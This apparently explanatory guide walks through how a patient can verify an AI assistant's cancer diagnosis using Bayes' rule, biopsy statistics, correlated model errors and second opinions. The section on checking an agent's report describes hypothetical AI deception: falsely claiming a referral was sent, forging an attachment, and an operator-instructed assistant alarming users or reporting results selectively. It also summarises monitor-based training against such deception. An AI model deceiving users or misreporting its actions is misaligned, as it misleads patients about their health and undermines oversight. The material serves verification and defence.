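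To judge whether the study is sound, she can check how many patients it followed and how many the researchers lost track of. Suppose it began with 200 patients and lost contact with 20. Of the remaining 180, 108 had died within two years, which gives the 60%. If all 20 missing patients survived, the true share was 108 out of 200, or 54%. If all 20 died, it was 128 out of 200, or 64%. With 180 patients, chance adds a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. It would be more honest to say that somewhat more than half of the study's patients died within two years, because "60%" makes the result sound more exact than it is.

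She should also check whether the journal has corrected or retracted the article, and look for newer studies of the same question. PubMed marks retracted papers and lists later papers that cite an article, which is a quick way to find newer figures. A doctor or medical librarian could do all this faster and would notice flaws she would miss.

### Whether several sources are really one

The charity's page and the news story also give 60%, but when she reads their references, she finds that both took the figure from the same journal article. The three sources therefore amount to one piece of evidence, and if the researchers made a mistake, all three contain it.

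The same thing happens with research on AI. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* gives almost the same figure as CIDRAP, Hedrih and BMJ Group. All four describe the same 250 answers, but a reader who found them all might think that four groups had tested chatbots.

Reports that agree cannot settle a disputed detail either if they share an origin. Mount Sinai's announcement gives the number of prompts in its study as more than a million, and so does Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), which quotes from the announcement. But The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation*, a commentary from the study's publisher, gives 3.4 million. The sources may have counted differently, but the Reuters story adds little support for the lower number.

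Even several separate sources can mislead if the assistant chose them. An assistant instructed to alarm its users could cite three real, careful studies and leave out ten others that found better survival. Every reference would pass the checks above, and the woman would still form a false belief. She needs to search for survival figures herself, because a check is independent only if the assistant did not produce, select or influence its result. A national cancer registry is a good place to start, because it is meant to record every cancer patient in a country rather than only those at one hospital.

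### Checking an agent's report of what it has done

Some assistants can take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose the woman's assistant has access to her email and tells her it has sent her referral letter and scan report to a liver clinic. She can check this more easily than the diagnosis, because sending a referral leaves records, and the assistant does not control all of them.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* why an agent's own report is poor evidence. They give an agent's behaviour two scores. The true score, *J*, depends on everything the agent did, and the observed score, *J*<sub>obs</sub>, depends only on what the person judging it can see. Suppose a referral that reaches the clinic is worth 1 and one that does not is worth 0. An agent that sends the referral scores 1 on both. An agent that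 sends nothing but reports success has a true score of 0 and an observed score of 1, so someone who grades only the reports would reward both agents equally.

Their remedy is to train the agent alongside a monitor, a second model that reads the complete record of the agent's work and points out any deception. A third model, the verifier, checks what the monitor found. The monitor gains *c* points for exposing a real deception, gets 0 for correctly finding none, and loses *c* points for a false accusation or a missed deception. When the verifier confirms a deception, the agent loses points.

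Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent does best by being honest, provided the expected penalty exceeds the advantage that deception gains from the incomplete view. With a large enough penalty, this also holds for an imperfect verifier whose scores are off by less than *c*/2. Larger errors could make a false accusation score higher than a correct all-clear, because the two are only *c* points apart. In tests with three small models, the method did 26.0% better than the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-playing tasks.

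Both the proof and the method need a complete record of the agent's work, which the woman does not have. She can still look for parts of it:

- A confirmation number in the chat is weak evidence, because the agent could have made it up.
- The sent folder of her email account is better evidence if she opens it herself. It shows that a message left the account, though not that it arrived, and an agent with full access to the account might be able to alter the folder.
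- The clinic's own record of receiving the referral is the strongest of the three, because the agent did not write it. She should get the phone number from the clinic's website or an old letter. If she uses a number from the agent, the check depends on the agent again.

A person can check a genuine record and still miss a false report. In AgentDecept's example of the forged return label, the sent folder would have shown a message with a correctly named attachment, and only someone who opened it would have discovered the forgery. The woman should therefore ask the clinic whose scan report it received, and whether the letter asks for an urgent appointment.

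If the clinic cannot find the referral, the agent may still have sent it, since staff may take a few days to register new letters. She can ask how long that usually takes and send a second copy herself in the meantime. Handling a duplicate takes the clinic a few minutes, but she could lose weeks if she wrongly assumes the letter arrived.

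## Testing the claim independently of the system

The scan report and the cited study show the woman what other people wrote. To find out what is in her liver, she needs a test on her own body, such as a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue with a needle and a laboratory examines it. She then has to combine the result with what she believed before the test. That belief so far rests mainly on what the assistant told her, so she first needs to know how reliable the assistant is.

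### What the statement alone is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 30% chance is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

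Suppose that 30% of women like her with spots on the liver have cancer, and that an assistant giving its own reading says "cancer" to 98% of those who have it and 18% of those who do not. All the figures for her case are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.18, or 5.4. If the assistant says "cancer", her odds of having it rise from 0.43 to 2.33, a probability of 70%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such women, 300 have cancer, and the assistant tells 294 of them so. It also tells 126 of the 700 women without cancer that they have it. Of the 420 women told they have cancer, 294, or 70%, do. An assistant with these error rates would be wrong about the other 30% even if it were sincere.

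Now suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has instructed the assistant to say "cancer" whatever the truth. The chance of hearing "cancer" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98, or 98.4%, if she has cancer, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 34.4%, if she does not. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.9, and her belief rises only to 55%. If she were certain of the instruction, she would expect to hear "cancer" either way, so the ratio would be 1 and her belief would stay at 30%. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a paper on the economics of information, calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged.

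A 20% suspicion that the company instructed the assistant to always say "cancer" makes that answer much less trustworthy, because the answer is itself evidence of the instruction. An assistant with the instruction says "cancer" to every woman, while one without it says so to 42%. Once she hears the word, the chance that the company gave the instruction rises from 20% to 37%.

The suspicion would not matter if the assistant had told her that the spots were harmless. An assistant under orders to alarm her would never say that, so the answer could only be its own reading. Her estimate of the chance of cancer would fall to about 1%, with or without the suspicion. A statement against the speaker's interest is therefore as good evidence as it would be if she had no suspicion, provided she has guessed the interest correctly.

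In practice she does not know any of these numbers. To find the 98% and the 18%, someone would have to run the assistant on many cases with known outcomes. The 30% also has to be an estimate made before anyone interpreted her papers. If it came from a radiologist who had read the same scan report as the assistant, the assistant's answer would add much less. But the calculation is useful even with rough numbers, because it shows which of them matter most.

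### Adding a biopsy

Suppose the biopsy detects 90% of cancers (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of people who have none (its specificity). A positive result is then 0.90 / 0.02, or 45, times as likely if she has cancer as if she doesn't. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1, so it divides her odds of having cancer by about ten.

| What she thinks of the assistant | Belief before the biopsy | After a positive result | After a negative result |
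|---|---|---|---|
| It gave its own reading | 70% | 99% | 19% |
| 20% chance it would say "cancer" regardless | 55% | 98% | 11% |
| It would certainly say "cancer" | 30% | 95% | 4% |

A good test makes the speaker's honesty matter much less. Before the biopsy, her view of the assistant's honesty changes her belief by 40 percentage points. After a positive result, it changes her belief by only 4 points, and she would probably make the same decisions at 95% as at 99%.

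It matters more after a negative result, because this biopsy misses one cancer in ten. At 19% her doctor might well want to repeat the biopsy, while at 4% it might be reasonable to wait and scan her again.

Published figures suggest that the invented ones are plausible. The review *Fine-Needle Aspiration Biopsy of Hepatocellular Carcinoma and Related Hepatocellular Nodular Lesions* puts the sensitivity of fine-needle biopsy for liver cancers at around 90%, with a range of 67% to 100%, and its specificity at 100%. In one large study that the review cites, positive results were always right, but negative results were right only 59.1% of the time. Combined with the study's overall accuracy of 92.4%, this implies that about 89% of the patients had cancer. Out of 1,000 such patients, the biopsy would miss 76 cancers and correctly clear 110 people. A negative result is much more reliable for someone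 who was less likely to have cancer in the first place.

A biopsy can also miss more cancers when the spots are small, up to 30% in those under 10 mm, according to *WFUMB Review Paper. Incidental Findings in Otherwise Healthy Subjects, How to Manage*. If the woman's spots were that small, a negative result would lower her belief from 70% to 42% rather than to 19%.

A real biopsy can also fail to give an answer. *Ultrasound-guided percutaneous biopsy for focal liver lesions* (Pöschel, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 322 first biopsies at a hospital in Leipzig, nearly all of them for suspected cancer. The biopsy led to a diagnosis in 270 cases (84%), and in 35 of these the diagnosis was not what the doctors had expected. In 32 cases the pathologist reported only normal liver tissue. Eight of those patients had a second biopsy, and four of the eight had cancer. The doctors probably repeated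 the biopsy in the patients who worried them most, so the share with cancer among all 32 may be lower.

The woman should therefore ask whether the sample contained any of the spot. "Harmless cyst" is a finding about the spot, while "normal liver tissue" may mean the needle missed it. A result of "cancer" would not confirm the assistant's claim that the cancer came from the bowel. Of the 157 Leipzig patients whose cancer had spread to the liver from elsewhere, 18 had a primary tumour in the lower digestive tract and 47 had one in the pancreas.

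Whether a biopsy is worth the risk is a separate question. In Leipzig, eight patients (2.5%) had complications that prolonged their treatment. One complication was life-threatening, but nobody died from the procedure. Her doctor may prefer to start with an ultrasound scan using an injected contrast agent. The WFUMB review cites a German study of 1,349 liver lesions in which this method left 6.8% without a definite diagnosis, though a definite diagnosis can still be wrong.

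### What makes a test independent

She gets the figures in the table by multiplying her odds by the assistant's likelihood ratio and then by the biopsy's. This is correct only if the biopsy's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. If the assistant can influence the biopsy, she may count the same false alarm twice. To judge whether it can, she needs to know who chose the test, who handled the sample, who read the result, and whether the person reading it knew the assistant's answer.

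**The choice of test.** An accurate report of a badly chosen test can mislead even a careful listener. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 women have cancer, and a company offers a blood test that is positive for all of them and for three in seven of the others. The test is then positive for 600 women, 300 of whom have cancer, so a positive result means a 50% chance of cancer. If women buy an urgent consultation once the chance reaches 50%, the company sells 600 consultations, half of them to women without cancer. The company has not lied, and every customer may know exactly how the test works. Economists who study persuasion use a similar example, in which a prosecutor chooses the investigation that a judge will see.

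The biopsy in the table would be positive for about 284 of the same 1,000 women, and 270 of those would have cancer. A doctor with nothing to sell should therefore choose which test to use. The assistant can harmlessly suggest a biopsy that the doctor would have ordered anyway, but she should check that the assistant's referral letter is for the same biopsy. Someone also has to choose which spot to sample, since about two-thirds of the Leipzig patients had more than one.

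A laboratory may mix up two patients' samples. The woman can ask to see the label when the doctor takes hers, and check the name and date of birth on the result, as she did with the scan report. A home testing kit from the company would be worse, because the company would handle the sample and gains from a positive result.

Even correct handling cannot make a small sample represent the whole organ. A typical needle core contains about 1/50,000 of the liver, according to *Histological and Molecular Evaluation of Liver Biopsies*. Ultrasound or a CT scan helps the doctor aim at the spot, but the pathologist can judge only the tissue that comes out.

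If a patient pastes her pathologist's report into the assistant whose claim she is checking, the explanation she gets is not independent of the assistant, even though the tissue test was. An assistant instructed to alarm her could turn "no malignant cells" into "cancer cannot be excluded". She can read the pathologist's conclusion herself and ask the doctor what it means. If the laboratory uses AI software to examine the slides, she can also ask whether it is built on the same model as her assistant, since the two might then make the same mistakes.

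A pathologist with no connection to the company can still be influenced by its assistant's answer. The best evidence for this comes from a randomised trial with human experts, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore and colleagues, 2022). Specialists read sets of 18 skin biopsies drawn from 90 cases. Healio (2022) reports that 149 specialists made 5,322 interpretations. They first read the slides with no earlier diagnosis, then read the same cases more than a year later with a diagnosis from an experienced colleague.

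When the colleague's diagnosis was more severe, the specialists were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis as when they saw no earlier opinion. When it was milder, they were 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder one. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) adds that the results were similar for specialists who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. A pathologist's promise to ignore the AI's answer is therefore a poor safeguard, and it is better to leave the answer off the request form.

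The trial concerned skin samples and opinions from colleagues, so an AI's answer could have a larger or smaller effect on how a pathologist reads a liver biopsy. In the invented case, suppose that a pathologist who has read "AI diagnosis: cancer" classifies doubtful samples as cancer, which raises sensitivity to 95% but lowers specificity to 90%. For a woman whose chance of cancer was 30% before the biopsy, a positive result then means an 80% chance instead of 95%.

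An expert can be given the facts of the case without the AI's answer. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists examined 99 moles and melanomas. They agreed unanimously on 36 when they saw only the tissue, and on 51 when they also had clinical information. Greater agreement does not prove greater accuracy, because shared information can lead a whole panel to the same mistake. Still, the woman's pathologist should probably know her age, her blood results and what the scan showed.

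### True results, selectively reported

A test can meet all these conditions and still mislead if someone else chooses which results she sees. Suppose the company arranges ten different blood tests. Each is positive for 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, and the tests' errors are unrelated. The assistant then tells her, truthfully, that a test came back positive.

If that had been the only test, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and her belief would rise from 30% to 79%. But a healthy woman who takes ten such tests has a 65% chance of at least one false positive, and a woman with cancer is almost certain to have at least one positive. If the assistant would mention any positive result and leave out the rest, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, and her belief should rise to 40%.

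The complete results might even support the opposite conclusion. One positive and nine negatives would practically rule out cancer, yet the assistant could report only the positive without saying anything false.

She can protect herself by agreeing with her doctor, before the test, on which result would change their minds, and by asking the laboratory for every result under her name. If the company says it ran only one test, she would have to check that claim too.

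### Why talk carries less than documents

So far this section has started from percentages that describe the assistant's habits. Economists have also worked out how a speaker would behave if it had something to gain and listeners knew that. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into two approaches. In one, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify what it says. In the other, called "cheap talk", the speaker can say anything without penalty, and nobody can verify it.

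*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cheap talk using a model in which a sender knows a number that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects both of them. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the number.

A simplified version of the woman's case shows why. Suppose the urgency of her condition lies somewhere between 0 (she can wait) and 1 (she should see a specialist today), with every value equally likely. She wants to act with urgency equal to the true value, and the company always wants her to act with 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between how urgently she acts and how urgently that side wants her to act.

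If she believed exact figures, the company would add 0.1 to each. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more, so an exact scale could not last, but one with two grades can. The company calls her case "not urgent" if the true value is below 0.3 and "urgent" if it is above. She responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the true value is exactly 0.3, the company would like her to respond with 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by moving the cutoff.

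A third grade is impossible with this conflict of interest. If the company wanted 0.25 more urgency than she did, even two grades would be impossible, and its words would carry no information. If it wanted only 0.01 more, seven grades would be possible. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It requires that the sender have private knowledge of the truth and be able to lie without penalty, and that each side know what the other wants and reason correctly about it. The woman's assistant does not know what is in her liver, and she does not know how far the company's interests differ from hers. An AI model also need not choose its statements strategically. In AgentDecept, some models deceived users far more often than others under the same kinds of pressure.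 The theory therefore applies better to the company that writes the instructions than to the program that follows them. It still gives her a reason to trust an assistant more if its operator gains nothing from alarming her.

Milgrom analysed a case in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision, although he would rather hide the unfavourable data.

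The reason is that silence looks bad. Suppose a private clinic that sells cancer treatment has a laboratory report grading the woman's spots from 1 (harmless) to 5 (certainly cancer), with each grade equally likely. The clinic wants her to believe the grade is high. If it refused to show the report, she might assume the average, 3, so a clinic with a 4 or a 5 would show it. Silence would then suggest a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a clinic with a 3 would show its report too. That would leave only 1 and 2, and a clinic with a 2 would also do better to show its report. Only a clinic with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the report, so she can infer from silence that the grade is 1.

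This argument works only if the listener notices that something is missing and draws the right conclusion. Milgrom notes that the buyer must in effect be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. Likewise, the woman should assume that the one positive blood test was the most alarming result the company had.

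The argument also weakens when silence can have an innocent reason. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He reports only good results, so the buyer cannot tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one.

Biopsies have the same weakness. Suppose a laboratory owned by the company gets no answer from 16% of samples, about the share in Leipzig, and releases only positive results. The woman starts at 55% and hears nothing. She would stay at 55% if she assumed the biopsy was inconclusive, and drop to 11% if she knew it was negative. Because she can't tell which happened, she should drop to 23%.

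A document is stronger evidence than talk only if the person or system presenting it cannot easily fake it and the reader can tell whether it is complete. A pathology report that an AI assistant types into the chat meets neither condition, because the assistant could easily make it up and the patient cannot tell whether anything has been left out. The hospital's copy is much harder to fake, and the laboratory's list of all the samples it received from the patient would show whether a report is missing.

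## Getting a second opinion

A biopsy takes time to arrange and carries some risk, so the woman may first want somebody else to look at the evidence she already has. She could ask a radiologist, a cancer specialist or another AI system. They can't examine her cells without a biopsy, but they may notice if the assistant misread her papers. Their agreement with the assistant is much stronger evidence if they would have noticed such a mistake than if they would probably have made it too.

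### How to ask

Asking another chatbot whether the assistant's answer is right is the easiest check, but a poor one, because both may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to mark other models' answers. This method marked a wrong answer as correct whenever the first model had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the first.

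The woman will learn more if she gives the second source the scan report, the blood results and, if it can read them, the scan images. If she passes on only the assistant's summary, the second source inherits whatever the assistant misread or left out. An error in the scan report would still mislead anyone who reads only the text. A source that lacks a document may also guess. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Two of the ten questions that were hardest for the models asked about an official resolution that nobody had attached, and at most one model got either of them right.

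She should get the second source's answer before sharing the first. In the trial with skin biopsies, specialists who saw a colleague's more severe diagnosis became more likely to give a more severe one themselves. She can still describe her symptoms and history, leaving out only the assistant's conclusion. If the second source is an AI system, she should start a new conversation, preferably with another company's product. An assistant that remembers earlier chats may already have the first answer, and another product from the same company may have the same instruction to alarm users.

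An open question works better than a closed one. "Is this bowel cancer that has spread?" assumes a diagnosis, and language models often accept such assumptions. "What could explain these findings, and what would you do next?" allows for cysts, an infection or a different cancer. Agreement between two sources is also stronger evidence when the question is open. They will often agree by luck on a yes-or-no answer, but they are much less likely to pick the same disease by luck from dozens of possibilities.

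Finally, she should compare the reasons as well as the verdicts. If one source points to the shape of the spots on the scan and the other to her blood results, a single mistake in the papers is unlikely to explain both verdicts. If both rely on the word "suspicious" in the scan report, they have given her only one reason. If their reasons contradict each other, at least one of them made a mistake in reaching "cancer". She should also check the reasons themselves, because in the Colombian study only about half of the laws and rulings that the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or did not exist.

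After the second source has given its own answer, she can show it the assistant's answer and ask what would explain any difference. Waiting until then keeps the first answer from influencing the second, and the explanation may reveal a detail that one of them overlooked.

### What agreement adds

Before the biopsy, the woman believed she had a 70% chance of having cancer, assuming that the assistant gave its own reading. She believed this because 294 of the 420 women whom the assistant told they had cancer did have it.

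A second, equally accurate source then reads the same women's papers. It correctly identifies cancer in 288 (98%) of the 294 who have it. How many of the 126 false alarms it repeats depends on how its errors correlate with the assistant's.

| How the second source relates to the assistant | False alarms it repeats, out of 126 | Her belief if it says "cancer" | Her belief if it says "no cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
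| Its errors are independent | 23 (18%) | 93% | 5% |
| It repeats 60% of the false alarms | 76 (60%) | 79% | 10% |
| It copies the assistant's answer | 126 (100%) | 70% | It never disagrees |

Bayes' rule gives the same results. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.18, or 5.4, if the errors are independent, and 0.98 / 0.60, or 1.6, if the second source repeats 60% of the false alarms. Agreement from a copy has a ratio of 1, so collecting more copies gives her no more evidence.

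The difference between 93% and 79% matters if she then has the biopsy and the result is negative. Her belief would fall from 93% to 56%, or from 79% to 28%. At 56%, her doctor would have a much stronger reason to suspect that the needle missed.

After one "cancer" answer and one independent "no cancer" answer, her belief falls to 5%, well below the 30% she started from. These invented sources raise many false alarms but miss only 2% of cancers, so a "no" is far stronger evidence than a "yes". If the second source missed 10% of cancers, her belief would end up at 22%. She needs to know how often the second source misses cancer before she takes comfort from a reassuring answer.

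The second source can also protect her against a dishonest first one. With a 20% suspicion that the company ordered the assistant to say "cancer" regardless, she started from 55%. Agreement from an independent source she trusts would raise this to 87%. Agreement from another assistant from the same company would raise it only to 65%, because that assistant would have the same instruction if there was one.

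Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople can decide which experts to believe, gives the general condition. Suppose that source X accepts a claim and source Y then accepts it as well. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y accepts the claim | X accepts it and it is true) > P(Y accepts the claim | X accepts it and it is false)

In the middle row of the table these probabilities are 0.98 and 0.60, so agreement adds something. Goldman's example of agreement that adds nothing is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement gives no further reason to believe the guru, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. Y's agreement can add nothing even if Y doesn't always follow X, for example if Y goes along with X in 40% of the cases where X is right and 40% of the cases where X is wrong.

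A source can meet the condition by reaching its view without going through X, as a second eyewitness would. It can also meet it by hearing X's reasons, looking for objections that X never considered, and agreeing only after answering them. The woman has a chance of getting both if she follows the advice to withhold the first answer and then reveal it.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible difficulty is that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If a liver surgeon trusts a particular radiologist with her own scans, her trust is some evidence that he is good, even if she would repeat anything he told her. But this is evidence of his general reliability, so it hardly helps a patient who already knows he is good and wants to know whether he is right this time.

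### Asking the same system again

Asking the same assistant again under neutral conditions can help establish what it represents as true, but reveals little about whether it is right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little a person learns by asking the same model again. They gave 15 small models that anyone can download 529 questions whose numerical answers can only be estimated, and collected 2.51 million answers. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

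Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from one attempt to the next. For the median model, 91% of the variation in error came from the model's typical mistake on each question, which every attempt shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič convert this share, ρ, into an effective number of independent answers:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

With *N* = 30 and ρ = 0.906, thirty answers from one model are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Answers from thirty different models would be worth about 1.7, because the models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. These were small models answering unusually hard estimation questions, so the figures may not apply to a leading assistant reading a scan report, but the arithmetic applies to any source that makes the same mistakes when asked again.

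### Asking a different AI system

Different AI systems make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, from the AI platform Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

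Two models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict even if they are unrelated, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two strangers might pick the same one. But other results are harder to explain this way. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. A customer who consulted both would probably think she had two independent opinions.

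Getting a second opinion from a different company's model helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A person who consults the two best assistants may therefore get the same wrong answer from both. The researchers found the same pattern when 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well job applicants' CVs fitted a vacancy.

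The Colombian study covers newer models. Manrique and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to these 15, without access to the internet:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best, in that order
- GLM 4.6, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, WizardLM-2 8x22B and Qwen3 235B
- Nemotron 49B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B, Nova Lite 1.0 and Command R

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option out of three 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

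The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so a person who had picked a model at random would usually have done better by using the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote would have helped far more if the models' errors had been independent. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions, and a majority of 15 such models with independent errors would have been right at least 98% of the time.

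The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the models collectively "know" the answer. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

These percentages measure how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. The 60% in the woman's calculation is how often the second source gives any wrong answer when the first one is wrong. The Colombian results are somewhat encouraging on this point, since the models split on 67% of the questions and all failed on only 1.6%. A second model often disagrees with a mistaken first one, which can at least warn her that something needs checking.

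Models also share forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro cites earlier research that found the figure is usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and likens the three models to a single forecaster whose answers vary randomly.

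The 0.77 probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. If one forecaster answered 60% to every question and another answered 40%, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even though they shared no mistaken belief about any particular event. Still, the woman should not treat three chatbots that all say "about 60%" as three separate estimates of her chance of dying.

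### AI second opinions in medicine

Some systems imitate a hospital meeting where several specialists discuss a patient. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 190 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their diagnoses. The researchers ran eight models separately: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Gemma-4-31B and three versions of Qwen.

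For each case, the model chose up to five specialist roles, such as neurologist or radiologist. It wrote an opinion in each role without seeing the other opinions, then combined them into a shared report. In each role, it then voted to accept the report or object to it, and it revised the report for up to five rounds. This procedure follows the advice above to get separate opinions first and criticism afterwards.

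The final reports that followed a set structure averaged between 2.20 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 2.77 for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a scale from 0 to 3. Pooled across the models, they scored higher than the leading specialist's separate opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in ranking the patient's problems, staying faithful to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently. But the combined report also took more computing, and Bokov and colleagues caution that such gains do not prove that discussion was the cause.

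The roles eventually agreed on 97.8% of the reports. With Qwen3.5-27B, all the specialists rejected every first draft, then accepted the revised report in almost every case. For a patient, this agreement is weak evidence that a report is right, because one model played every role, so its specialists had the same knowledge and the same gaps. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see and revise each other's estimates, the spread between answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed.

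The scores may be unreliable. An AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded all the reports, including its own. Bokov and colleagues had adjusted its instructions so that its scores would match ratings from six doctors, but on cases kept aside for validation it still differed from the doctors by 0.78 points on average. The gap was 1.67 points, on a scale that spans 3 points, for the quality of the final conclusion. That score includes whether the diagnosis was right, which matters most to the woman, so the study is weakest on the question she most needs answered. The cases also date from 2015 to 2023, so some may have been in the models' training data.

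### Second opinions from doctors

A doctor giving a second opinion can examine the patient and order tests as well as read her records. Published studies differ widely on how often these opinions change the diagnosis, mostly because their patients differ.

In 2017, Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, reported one of the best-known results on second opinions. Its researchers compared the first and final diagnoses of 286 patients whom primary-care providers had referred to its general medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis confirmed the first in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and replaced it in 21%. Mayo Clinic combined the last two groups at the start of its announcement, stating that as many as 88% of patients go home with a new or refined diagnosis.

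Primary-care providers often refer patients because the case is puzzling, so these figures do not mean that one in five ordinary diagnoses is wrong. The sample also included every referral from nurse practitioners and physician assistants but only an equal number from doctors, although the researchers found no significant difference between these groups. The researchers treated the final diagnosis as correct, which is reasonable when the second team had more test results, but Bokov and colleagues note that researchers cannot always establish which of two opinions was more accurate.

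When patients seek a second opinion themselves, complete changes of diagnosis seem to be somewhat rarer. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* describes a national second-opinion programme that confirmed 57% of diagnoses, clarified 17% and changed 15%. In a study of lung cancer patients covered by the same review, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases and on the treatment in 37%. The woman therefore has good reason to ask about treatment separately, even if both doctors agree that she has cancer.

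*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* reports the closest match to her case. Among 30 patients with bowel cancer, a second opinion changed the diagnosis in a way that affected treatment for only one, whose disease was found to be more advanced when doctors looked again at the scans. With so few patients, the true rate could be as high as 17%. The result is also of limited use to her because nobody has yet confirmed that she has cancer.

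Having a specialist re-examine tissue can change much more. In *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, specialists re-examined 138 samples from the mouth, jaw and face, and in 43% of cases their diagnosis differed enough to affect treatment or outlook. The review *Second opinions for spinal surgery* shows how much the setting matters. First and second diagnoses agreed for 53% of patients in one of its studies and 96% in another. If the woman's biopsy gives a doubtful result, a second pathologist can examine the same slides without another needle biopsy.

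A doctor's errors may also overlap with an AI system's, because language models learn from what people write. Spiro found that on questions from before the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasters and the three models leaned the same way on the same subjects (a correlation of 0.87). For later questions the correlation was −0.28. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from only five subject categories. A more practical danger is that the doctor puts her papers into the same assistant before answering. She can find out by asking the doctor.

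### When the opinions differ

Suppose a radiologist reads the woman's papers and thinks the spots are probably harmless cysts, while the assistant insists they are cancer. The woman should first check whether both had the same evidence. If the radiologist saw the images and the assistant saw only the written report, the disagreement may come from the report's wording, and the radiologist's reading deserves more weight.

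Next she can find exactly where they disagree. They may agree on what the report describes but not on what it means, or agree on the diagnosis but not on the 60%. She can ask each of them which result would change its answer. If both name a biopsy, she can settle the matter that way without judging which of them is the better expert.

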